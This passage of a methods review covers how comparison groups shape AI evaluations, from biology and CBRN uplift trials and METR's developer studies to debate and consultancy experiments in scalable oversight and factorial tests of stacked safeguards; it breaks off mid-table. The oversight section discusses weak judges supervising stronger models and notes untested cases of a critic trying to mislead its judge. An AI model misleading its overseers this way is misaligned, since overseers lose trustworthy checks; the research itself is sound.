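*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a retitled version of their interview study with 16 experts, describes similar problems. Some of the experts' studies limited the comparison group to basic internet search or other tools without AI, while others gave it human experts or different software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion before GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, so a study of Copilot measures what it adds to those earlier tools. Two studies can therefore report different uplifts for the same model because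 their comparison groups had different help.

The experts suggested that researchers hand out restricted laptops, block websites, and schedule the groups at different times. They also suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. The experts propose removing those participants from the analysis, but this makes the groups less comparable, so the analysis without them is safer as a check on the main result than as a replacement for it.

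Payment is harder to get right because bonuses for success, which help to imitate a determined attacker, also give the comparison group a reason to cheat. And some people will not join a study that might deny them AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had this problem in its experiment with software developers.

The AI group's treatment can also change during a study. An interviewee who worked on cybersecurity told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more requests after an update, and that the researchers could no longer access the earlier version. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison between the groups is still fair, but it measures the effect of access to a changing product. If the update reaches only some of them, people in the same group receive different treatments.

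These interviews show that such problems occur, but not how often. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts, but only 16 took part, and only one of those worked for an AI company.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) took unusual care over the comparison group. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone, using safe materials, on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

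Everyone had the same four-hour lesson in using AI before the assignment, so the lesson could not explain a difference between the groups. The two groups worked in separate rooms on laptops and phones that the researchers supplied. For the internet group, chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines were blocked on both the devices and the network, as were email and messaging. Participants in this group could read online forums but not post questions.

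The main outcome was completing the three core tasks of the process. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so, a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group and 55.3 per cent of the internet group succeeded, although chance could explain that too.

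Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The analysis was unplanned, and the interval includes both a moderate reduction in success and more than a doubling, so the result is weak evidence of a modest benefit.

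Substitution seems unlikely to explain why the main result showed no benefit. In a survey at the end, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group said they had occasionally used AI to help with the study, in no more than a quarter of their sessions. Excluding them did not change any of the conclusions. Even if all four had used AI throughout, and everyone in the AI group had too, the difference in exposure would have been 95 percentage points instead of 100. Dividing by 0.95 to adjust for this changes the gap from −1.4 points to −1.5.

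The survey may have missed some use. The rules forbade AI and private study outside the sessions, but the laboratory's firewall could not block AI use at home. Still, hidden use would have to be very common to matter much. A more obvious explanation is that the tasks were too hard for a trial of this size. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. At the rates that occurred, they had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

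The AI group's exposure varied much more, from almost no use to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) per person over the eight weeks. Two in five people never uploaded an image, though photographs of an experiment can help a model diagnose what went wrong. The trial therefore measured the effect of giving novices access to AI, which may be smaller than the effect of using it well. Hong and colleagues did not find that heavier users did better at growing cells, but this is weak evidence about the effect of using AI more, because heavy and light users may differ in other ways.

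The intervention also changed during the trial. The AI group gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, both too late to have had much influence. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and developers have since released far more capable ones, so the trial is poor evidence about what a novice could do with AI today. Hong and colleagues advise against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

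Researchers sometimes give the comparison group a substitute for the intervention. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Five had an AI model and the internet, and five had only the internet. When participants in either group got stuck, an expert gave them some help. On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the internet group completed the whole procedure.

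With five people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The help also changed what the study compared, because the comparison group could consult an expert as well as use the internet. Romero-Severson and colleagues wanted participants to get as far as possible to see where people ran into trouble, which is a sensible aim for a pilot. They warn that, because of the help, the internet group's success should not be taken as the true rate for people without AI.

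### Planning from scratch and revising a plan

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased model in a three-group study. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The paper reports 527 participants, although the group sizes in its results add up to 531. The participants, none of them experts, wrote plans for imaginary attacks, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

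| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Search engine only | Revises the plan with the model |
| Control only | Search engine only | Does not take part |
| Treatment only | Plans with the model | Does not take part |

Gupta and colleagues measured how much the model helps people write a plan from scratch by comparing the treatment-only group with everyone who had used only a search engine on the first day. They measured how much it helps people improve a plan by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with its first-day plans. They counted an uplift as material only if both comparisons showed a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the grading scale.

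Only the radiological plans met that standard. Gupta and colleagues say that the developer then added safeguards in this area and that the model no longer exceeded the threshold when they repeated the test.

A weakness of the comparison for revised plans is that nobody revised a plan without the model. People usually improve their work when they return to it the next day. Suppose plans score 40 out of 100 on the first day and 52 after revision with the model. If people with only a search engine would have reached 47 by revising theirs, the model added 5 points, not 12. Gupta and colleagues could have measured this by inviting the control-only group back for a second day. Requiring a gain in both comparisons helps somewhat, because the comparison of plans written from scratch does not have this problem.

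People in the model groups seem to have used the model. For each of the four kinds of weapon, at least 96 per cent of the plans written with its help involved a conversation containing technical instruction. So a lack of uplift in the other three areas is unlikely to mean that participants ignored the model.

### Records to keep

Applying the correction requires knowing what each group used. Yet *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that researchers often leave out basic details such as the model's version, its settings and how they checked that people followed the rules.

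Access logs should show which tools each person opened in each session and how much they used them. The logs should cover both groups in the same way, since logs kept only for the AI group would give the 90 per cent figure in the school example but not the 30 per cent figure. Attempts to reach blocked sites are also worth recording, because people in the comparison group who keep trying to open a chatbot at work have probably opened one at home. Counts are usually enough, and researchers who want to keep the text of conversations need a reason and the participants' consent.

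Researchers should record the model's exact version, the developer's standing instructions, its filters and any connected tools, with the date of every change. Paskov and colleagues report that experts want developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study. Without that guarantee, researchers can run the same short set of test questions every week and look for sudden changes in the answers. In a trial of a safeguard, they should do this for the default model too, because an unnoticed update to it can make the safeguard look better or worse than it is.

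Logs miss what participants do on their own devices, so researchers also have to ask them. It is better to name the products and ask how often participants used them and for which tasks than to ask "Did you use AI?", because many people won't count the AI summary at the top of a search page. The same questionnaire can cover help from other participants and from staff.

If 5 per cent of the comparison group admit to using AI, the researchers can also report what the corrected estimate would be if the true figure were 10 or 20 per cent. To get honest answers, they should ask about AI use after participants have received their bonuses and promise that nobody will have to pay anything back.

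## Preventing selection from deciding the result

People who choose to use a safeguard often differ from those who don't in ways that affect the outcome. This selection effect can produce a large difference in outcomes between the two groups even when the safeguard does nothing. Access logs can show who used the safeguard, but not whether the two groups would have fared equally well without it.

Suppose a chatbot has an optional safety mode that has no effect. Over three months, careful users have a 1 per cent risk of coming to harm and careless users a 7 per cent risk, with or without the mode. Careful users are much more likely to switch it on, so 2 per cent of users with the mode on come to harm, compared with 6 per cent of the rest. The mode therefore appears to remove 4 percentage points of risk.

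| Users (invented) | Mode on | Mode off |
|---|---|---|
| Careful (1% risk) | 2,500 users, 25 harmed | 500 users, 5 harmed |
| Careless (7% risk) | 500 users, 35 harmed | 2,500 users, 175 harmed |
| All | 3,000 users, 60 harmed (2%) | 3,000 users, 180 harmed (6%) |

If the developer switched the mode on for everyone, 240 of the 6,000 users would be harmed, the same number as now. If it assigned the mode at random instead of letting users choose, about 4 per cent of each group would be harmed.

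A developer that knew which users were careful could make the comparison separately for careful and careless users, and would find no effect. In practice it might have only a questionnaire that classifies four users out of five correctly. Comparing users with the same questionnaire result reduces the apparent benefit only from 4 points to about 3, although the true benefit is zero. Collecting data on more users makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

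### LaLonde's test of statistical adjustment

The economist Robert LaLonde (1986) tested such adjustments on a programme whose effect he already knew from an experiment. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews his results and four decades of reanalysis.

The National Supported Work programme provided up to a year of supervised training to Americans with very poor job prospects. The women were on welfare, and the men were former drug addicts, former offenders or high-school dropouts. The programme's organisers randomly assigned about half the people in the evaluation to a control group. In LaLonde's sample, training raised men's annual earnings by $886 and women's by $851.

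LaLonde then compared the trainees with people from two national surveys instead of the control group, as a researcher without an experiment would have had to. The trainees had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with about $19,000 for the men in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and about $14,000 for those in the Current Population Survey (CPS).

| Estimated effect on men's 1978 earnings | Random control group | PSID | CPS |
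|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Growth in earnings since 1975 | $847 | $425 | $1,714 |
| Adjusted for all recorded characteristics and 1975 earnings | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

Even after LaLonde adjusted for every variable in his data, training appeared to lower men's earnings. Comparing growth in earnings gave the right sign, but when he also adjusted for age, the PSID estimate changed from $425 to −$749. For women, the same comparison gave $3,097 and $3,578, roughly four times the experimental result. Without the experiment, nobody could have known which estimate to believe, and LaLonde found that testing how well each model fitted the data helped little in choosing.

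Thirteen years later, Dehejia and Wahba reported much better results. They used a subset of the men, for whom they had earnings from both 1974 and 1975, and estimated each man's propensity score, the probability that someone with his characteristics would be in the programme. They then compared trainees with survey members who had similar scores, and ignored those who resembled no trainee. Their estimates came close to $1,794, the experimental result for this subset.

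Imbens and Xu tried a range of newer methods on the same men. With the CPS as the comparison, every estimate was positive and several were near $1,794. With the PSID, the estimates ran from $4 to $2,420. In LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks earnings for 1974, most of the newer estimates were negative even after Imbens and Xu dropped people without a good match.

They also ran a placebo test, which estimates the programme's effect on something it could not have changed. Training began after 1975, so the true effect on 1975 earnings was zero. Every method that used survey members estimated a large negative effect, including the methods that had come close to $1,794. So the adjustments probably had not made the groups comparable, and their success with the CPS may have been partly luck. However, the placebo test could not use 1975 earnings as a control, which made it harsher than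 the main analysis.

The developer of the safety mode could run a similar check with almost no effort by looking at the three months before the mode existed. If the users who later switched it on already had a 2 per cent risk, and the others already had 6 per cent, the mode can't have caused that difference. Adjusted comparisons sometimes pass such a test. Imbens and Xu cite a study of Massachusetts lottery players that had data on six years of earnings before the wins.

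### Hormone therapy and the target trial

Selection may have misled doctors for years about hormones and heart disease. In the Nurses' Health Study, which followed American nurses over decades, women taking hormones after the menopause had about 40 per cent less coronary heart disease than women who had never taken them. Other observational studies found similar results, and many doctors prescribed hormones partly to protect the heart.

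The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen with progestin or to a placebo. The researchers stopped this trial in 2002, after about five years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. At that point coronary heart disease was 29 per cent more common in the hormone group. The researchers' final estimate of the increase was 24 per cent, with a confidence interval that only just reached zero.

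The first explanation was that women who took hormones were richer, slimmer and more likely to look after their health. Humphrey, Chan and Sox (2002) reviewed the observational studies and found no clear protection in those that adjusted for social class. But healthier habits should have made hormones appear to protect against other diseases too, and the observational results largely matched the trial's finding that hormones increased strokes and breast cancer.

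A second explanation is that the researchers began counting after many of the women had already taken hormones for years without trouble. In the trial, the extra coronary risk was concentrated in the first years of treatment. A study that compares current users with non-users can therefore miss women who had a heart attack soon after starting.

Third, the women in the trial were 63 years old on average, and many were more than a decade past menopause, whereas most of the nurses had started hormones close to menopause. Later analyses of the trial suggested that coronary risk was lower for women who started hormones closer to menopause, but the evidence was not conclusive.

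Hernán and colleagues (2008) tested the last two explanations by analysing the nurses' records as if they came from a trial, a method now known as target trial emulation. Researchers first describe the trial that would answer their question, including who could join, what each group would do, when follow-up would begin and what would count as an outcome, and then apply the same rules to existing records. Hernán and colleagues compared nurses who had just started hormones with similar nurses who had not, and followed both groups from that point even if some nurses later stopped or started taking hormones.

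The 40 per cent reduction disappeared. Women who started hormones had 42 per cent more coronary disease in the first two years than women who did not, and about the same amount over the whole follow-up. The confidence interval for the first two years was wide (from 8 per cent less to 120 per cent more), but the pattern was close to the trial's. Because the data came from the same nurses, much of the original disagreement probably came from how researchers had compared the women, rather than from habits that nobody had recorded.

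For the safety mode, the equivalent mistake would be to compare people who have kept it on for three months with everyone else. A user who switched it on, had a crisis in the second week and deleted the app would not count as a user of the mode. An emulated trial would include everyone who switched the mode on and follow each person from that day. That corrects the timing, but careful people would still be more likely to choose the mode, so the developer would also need good data on how users differ.

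### Strict and lenient judges

Sometimes an administrative rule separates similar people into groups almost as well as a lottery does. Many courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges send defendants to prison more often than others, so whether a defendant goes to prison depends partly on who hears the case. The studies of electronic monitoring in Argentina and Cook County relied on these differences between judges.

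Suppose a strict judge imprisons 60 of every 100 defendants, and 47 of the 100 reoffend. A lenient judge imprisons 40 of every 100, and 45 of the 100 reoffend. If the strict judge would imprison everyone the lenient judge would, they disagree about only 20 defendants in 100. The two extra reoffenders must come from those 20, so prison raises reoffending among them by 2 ÷ 20, or 10 percentage points.

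This estimate applies only to borderline defendants. It gives no information about the 40 whom both judges would imprison, who have probably committed the most serious crimes, or the 40 whom neither would. It could help a government that wants slightly fewer prison sentences, but it would be a poor guide to abolishing them.

We also need to know what sentences the lenient judge gives the 20. Suppose 10 get probation and 10 get a fine, and prison raises reoffending by 4 points compared with probation and by 16 compared with a fine. The average is again 10, but replacing these prison sentences with probation would reduce reoffending by only 4 points, while replacing them with fines would reduce it by 16. As with the Head Start lottery, we can't work out the two effects from the single difference between the judges.

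The estimate is also wrong if strict judges are harsher on the defendants they don't imprison, for example by giving them longer probation. Part of the gap would then come from defendants who never went to prison.

An AI company could use this design if it randomly assigns flagged accounts to human reviewers, some of whom suspend users more readily than others. The result would apply to borderline accounts, meaning those on which reviewers would disagree. The company would also have to record whether the lenient reviewers sent a warning or did nothing.

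### Thresholds and gradual launches

Many safeguards switch on at a threshold. Suppose a classifier gives users a risk score from 0 to 100, and the chatbot shows a crisis line to everyone who scores 80 or more. Comparing all the users who see the crisis line with all those who don't would make it look harmful, because the users who see it are already in the most danger.

But users who score 79 and 81 are nearly alike. If the trend below the threshold of 80 suggests that 5.2 per cent of users who score 81 would come to harm, but only 4.2 per cent do, the crisis line appears to prevent harm to about 1 per cent of them. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It estimates the effect on people near the threshold, and it fails if something else begins at 80, such as a review by staff, or if people can control whether they score above or below the threshold.

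Developers also often launch a safeguard in one place before another. Suppose harmful answers fall from 30 to 24 per 10,000 conversations in Canada after the safeguard launches there, and from 28 to 26 over the same period in Australia, where it has not launched yet. The estimated effect is −6 − (−2), or −4 per 10,000. This is a difference-in-differences, like LaLonde's comparison of growth in earnings. It assumes that without the launch, the rate of harmful answers would have changed by the same amount in both countries.

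The assumption fails if the developer chose Canada because harm had just risen sharply there, since harm would probably have fallen back anyway. Evaluations of job training have the same problem. People tend to sign up after an unusually bad year, which economists call the Ashenfelter dip, and some of their later recovery is not due to the training.

Comparing late adopters with early ones can also mislead when a safeguard's effect grows over time. Suppose Australia's figure falls by 4 when it gets the safeguard, while Canada, which adopted it earlier, sees a further fall of 4 because the effect there is still growing. The difference is zero, so the safeguard appears to have no effect even though it works in both countries. The analyst can reduce this risk by comparing each new adopter only with places that don't yet have the safeguard. Better still, the developer can randomize the launch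 order.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used a staggered design with 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. They found that the tools raised coding productivity, but the gain did not fully carry through to software output. With AI agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own, code reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. Nobody in the study had to give up AI for an experiment. But the firms chose when to adopt, so a firm that bought the tools as it began an ambitious new project could distort the result.

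### METR's experiments with software developers

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, first used a randomised trial to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and paid the developers $150 an hour.

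The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. But across 246 tasks, they took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The raw gap was 34 per cent, which the researchers adjusted because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own predictions.

Cheating could not explain much of the result, since the researchers found only three cases of developers using AI in 54 screen recordings of tasks where it wasn't allowed. The developers knew their large, complicated projects very well, so the result doesn't show that AI slows down programmers in general. Becker and colleagues also noted that people who relied heavily on AI might have been less willing to take part in the study.

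That problem became much worse in the next experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the experiment's data were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to work without AI. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part, at a lower rate of $50 an hour.

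METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 18 per cent for the returning developers (interval −38 to +9 per cent) and by 4 per cent for the new developers (interval −15 to +9 per cent). The results suggest an improvement since early 2025, although both intervals include no change.

Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The researchers randomised the submitted tasks, so the experiment still compared similar tasks, but its result applied only to the tasks submitted. AI would probably have helped most with the tasks that developers held back.

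This selection can make the measured benefit of AI fall while the true benefit rises. In an invented example, AI saves 10 per cent of the time on every task in the first year, and developers submit all their tasks, so the trial finds a saving of 10 per cent. In the second year, AI saves 60 per cent on half of the tasks and 5 per cent on the other half, and developers submit only the second half. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the true saving has risen to 32.5 per cent, but the trial finds only 5 per cent.

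In METR's experiment, selection also occurred after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the slowest of those tasks, the ones they complete make working without AI look faster than it is.

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time AI saved. The missing tasks and developers do seem to have lowered the estimates, but other problems make the size and even the direction of the total error harder to judge. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken, though METR judged this problem less severe. The lower pay probably also discouraged some people, so not all of the selection was due to better AI.

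In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the blogger TFD tried to estimate how much the missing data mattered. AI saved about 6 per cent of the time across the whole sample. It saved 12 per cent on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5 per cent on the others. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, which gave a saving of about 20 per cent. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect, and says the figure is not a best guess. Analysing the submitted tasks can't show how much time AI saved on tasks that developers didn't submit.

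### When people will not give up the default

Higher pay might bring some developers back, but it could be expensive. In a survey for OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher would have given up 30 per cent of the team's computing power to keep AI coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. The trades were hypothetical, but they suggest that few of those researchers would accept an hourly fee to work without the agents for three months.

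A group without AI then consists of the people who care least about having it. A trial of a companion chatbot could fail in the same way, because the most attached users, who may be the most at risk, would be the first to refuse a month without it.

METR considered several ways to reduce this selection. Randomising by developer instead of by task would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but more of them would probably refuse to join, because half would have to work without AI for the whole study. Shorter experiments with higher pay might keep more developers in the study.

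METR (2026) also estimated the no-AI condition instead of running it. It collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with a coding agent and used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimates implied that AI made people between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. This comparison depends on the model's estimates, and the transcripts cover only the tasks for which people chose to use the agent.

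Surveys are cheaper but have their own biases. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial, in which developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

A larger gap appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8). These figures could both be right, since a person's output differs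 from a company's rate of progress. But employees had to imagine a way of working that they have given up, and the benchmark comparison assumes that the earlier trend would have continued.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a new design. Participants each had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster, and the researchers randomly gave each person either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

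Participants didn't have to work without AI and couldn't hold back tasks. But the design measures only how much the newer model improves results over the older one, Y(I) − Y(D). It doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with working without AI. One programming task is also a narrow basis for conclusions about research in general.

A developer testing a safeguard can usually do the same, by randomly giving users the chatbot with or without it. But users can still leave afterwards. Suppose that in each group of 1,000 users, 100 have a 20 per cent risk of harm and 900 have a 1 per cent risk, so 29 people come to harm. The safeguard protects nobody, but it annoys half of the high-risk users into switching to another chatbot, where their risk is the same. Among the 950 who remain, 19 come to harm, which is 2 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent in the group without the safeguard.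 To avoid mistaking this difference for a benefit, the developer has to follow up everyone it assigned, including those who left.

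## Choosing comparisons in experiments on AI oversight and safeguards

Experiments on language models avoid many of the selection effects that spoiled METR's second trial with software developers. Models can't decline to take part or drop out, and researchers can put the same question to the same model under every condition. But researchers still have to choose a comparison, and in research on a method called debate, that choice has largely determined how good the method looks.

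Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI systems that are better than they are at a task. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a strong model argue for different answers to a question, and a weaker judge decides which is right. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in a wrong answer will recognise it when the other copy points it out. Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a weaker language model as the judge.

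### Debate, consultancy and direct answering

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with two alternatives. In consultancy, a single strong model argues for one answer and the judge can question the model. In direct answering, the judge gets no help. The experiment used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, and every question had one right and one wrong answer.

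Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but its results against direct answering were mixed. In some tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. Most judges did better with a debate than when answering alone without the article, but they did better still when they could read the article themselves. In the text tasks where judges and debaters had the same information, one of the four judges, GPT-3.5, did better with debate, another showed no clear difference, and the weakest and strongest judges did better alone.

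Kenton and colleagues say that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because they made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believed every consultant would be right only 50 per cent of the time. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it prefers. On the text tasks without an article, the model preferred the right answer 84 per cent of the time, so the same judge would be right 84 per cent of the time. If debate made judges 75 per cent accurate, its accuracy would be 25 points higher than this judge's under ordinary consultancy, but 9 points lower than under open consultancy.

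Forcing the consultant to defend wrong answers imitates a worst case in which the people who rate a model's answers can't tell right from wrong, so the model learns to argue equally well for either. But a developer whose model normally gives its best answer would learn more from open consultancy, which is closer to its default.

Even with open consultancy, overall accuracy can hide whether judges are accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones. Kenton and colleagues found that judges believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, where one debater picks its answer and the other has to oppose it, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones. If the judge's verdicts are used to train the model, accepting wrong answers is probably the worse mistake, because it rewards the model for them.

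### What the critic adds

Debate differs from consultancy in several ways at once: the judge hears both sides, can compare them directly, and sees each side respond to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) separated these differences with two intermediate conditions. The models argued about short stories the judge had not read.

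| Condition | What the judge received | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Arguments for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Arguments for each answer, scored separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sets of arguments together | 75% |
| Debate | Both sets together, with a chance for each side to respond to the other | 77% |

Judge accuracy differed by nine points between single consultancy and debate. Using arguments for both answers accounted for four of those points, and letting the judge see them together accounted for three, so rebuttal could explain only the remaining two. Those two may have another explanation, since Arnesen and colleagues had trained the debaters to win debates and the consultants to win consultancies. The judge was just as accurate in single-round debates, which gave the debaters no opportunity for rebuttal.

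*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) used open consultancy as its main comparison. In open consultancy, a strong model proposed an answer and defended it. The debate condition added a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer. Both conditions used the same proposed answers, so the critic was the main difference between them. The judge decided whether each answer was correct, on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles.

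The study scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. If three-quarters of the answers were right, a judge who called every answer right would be 75 per cent accurate but would have a macro-F1 of only about 43 out of 100.

| Strong model and judge | Debate against open consultancy | First critique against the answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, programming | +14.0 points | +18.5 points |
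| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, logic | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, programming | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, programming | −0.2 | +2.3 |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings, although the gain in the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. It had no detectable effect in the other two, where the experiment could have missed gains smaller than about three to five points.

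The last column may matter more to a developer. Many developers already use a model to grade answers without any arguments, so the answer-only condition is closest to their default. The column also shows that a single critique is enough. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases with or without the later speeches. Since Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from extra rounds, a developer could probably leave them out.

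In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. In a sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. This could plausibly explain why debate failed, but five pairings are too few to establish it.

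A critic also uses more computing power and gives the judge more to read, either of which might help. To test this, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant, which produced and defended its own answer. The judge's score rose by 2.1 points on one programming pairing, which chance could explain, and fell by 5.6 on the other. So more argument alone was not enough, at least in programming. Elasky and colleagues used this setup, double consultancy, to control for extra computing, while Arnesen and colleagues had used double consultancy to measure the value of rebuttal, so the two studies' results for it answer different questions.

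### Comparing oversight with simple deference

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. A developer who ignored the judge and adopted the critic's verdict would have done about as well. The judge is meant to protect against an untrustworthy critic, but these critics were free to give their actual verdicts. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the judge would protect against a critic trying to mislead it.

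Deference is also a useful comparison when the judges are people. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on subjects such as medicine and contract law, and let them consult a model that they knew was usually but not always right. Participants were 55 per cent accurate on their own and 71 per cent accurate after talking to the model. That is an improvement, but they would have scored 75 per cent by simply accepting the model's answers, because the questions had been chosen so that it was right on three out of four.

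Some participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This did not clearly improve their overall accuracy, although they did better on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people using a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They suggest that the participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy raises scores without anyone detecting the model's mistakes, and it will stop working once the model can answer every question its supervisors can.

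### Testing one safeguard among several

Recchia and colleagues used a factorial design to test two changes in one experiment. Some participants saw the arguments for both answers, some heard about a bonus for good questioning, some got both changes, and some got neither. This design is also the clearest way to test a safeguard in a product that already has others.

Suppose a developer sends the same 100 harmful requests to four versions of a chatbot: one with refusal training, one with a filter on its answers, one with both, and one with neither.

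| Harmful outputs from 100 harmful requests (invented) | Without the filter | With the filter | Blocked by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without refusal training | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| With refusal training | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The filter blocks 40 harmful outputs when used alone but only 5 when the model also has refusal training. Statisticians call this difference of 35 an interaction, meaning the effect of one safeguard depends on whether the other is present. If the released chatbot already has refusal training, adding the filter prevents 5 harmful outputs compared with default deployment.

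Developers often test only some of the versions as a shortcut. They may start with an unprotected model and add each safeguard on its own. They would then credit the filter with blocking 40 outputs and the training with blocking 88, a total of 128 out of a possible 100. Or they may start with the full product and remove one safeguard at a time. They would then credit the filter with 5 and the training with 53, a total of 58, although together they block 93. Averaging the two results gives 22.5 for the filter and 70.5 for the training. These add up to 93, but the filter doesn't block 22.5 outputs in any version of the chatbot.

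The filter blocks about the same share of harmful outputs with the training (5 out of 12, or about 42 per cent) as without it (40 per cent). The number it blocks falls from 40 to 5 because fewer harmful outputs reach it, not because it mostly duplicates the training. By contrast, the filter in the first section's example blocked 70 per cent of requests on its own but only a quarter of those that got past the training, so those two safeguards did overlap. Publishing all four counts lets readers tell these cases apart.

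If someone finds a way around the training for a share f of the harmful requests, the filter blocks 5(1 − f) + 40f = 5 + 35f of every 100. At f = 0.2, it blocks 12.

Testing safeguards by removing them one at a time is especially risky when two of them do the same job. Suppose two filters both block the same 30 outputs. Removing either one changes nothing, so a developer might conclude that both are useless and drop them, letting all 30 through. Adding safeguards one at a time fails when they only work together. Suppose a classifier alerts a human reviewer, who blocks outputs only after an alert. Adding either one alone blocks nothing.

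Testing every combination of k safeguards requires 2^k versions of the product, or 32 for five safeguards. Detecting an interaction also takes about four times as many test cases as detecting an average effect of the same size, assuming equal groups with similar variation in each. A developer who can't run that many tests could test the full product, versions that each lack one safeguard, and versions that each lack a pair of safeguards that seem likely to overlap.

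Elasky and colleagues ran a small factorial experiment of this kind on their first programming pairing. They kept the arguments the same but varied the judge's size and the wording of its instructions.

| Judge | Score with open consultancy | Score with debate | Approximate gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
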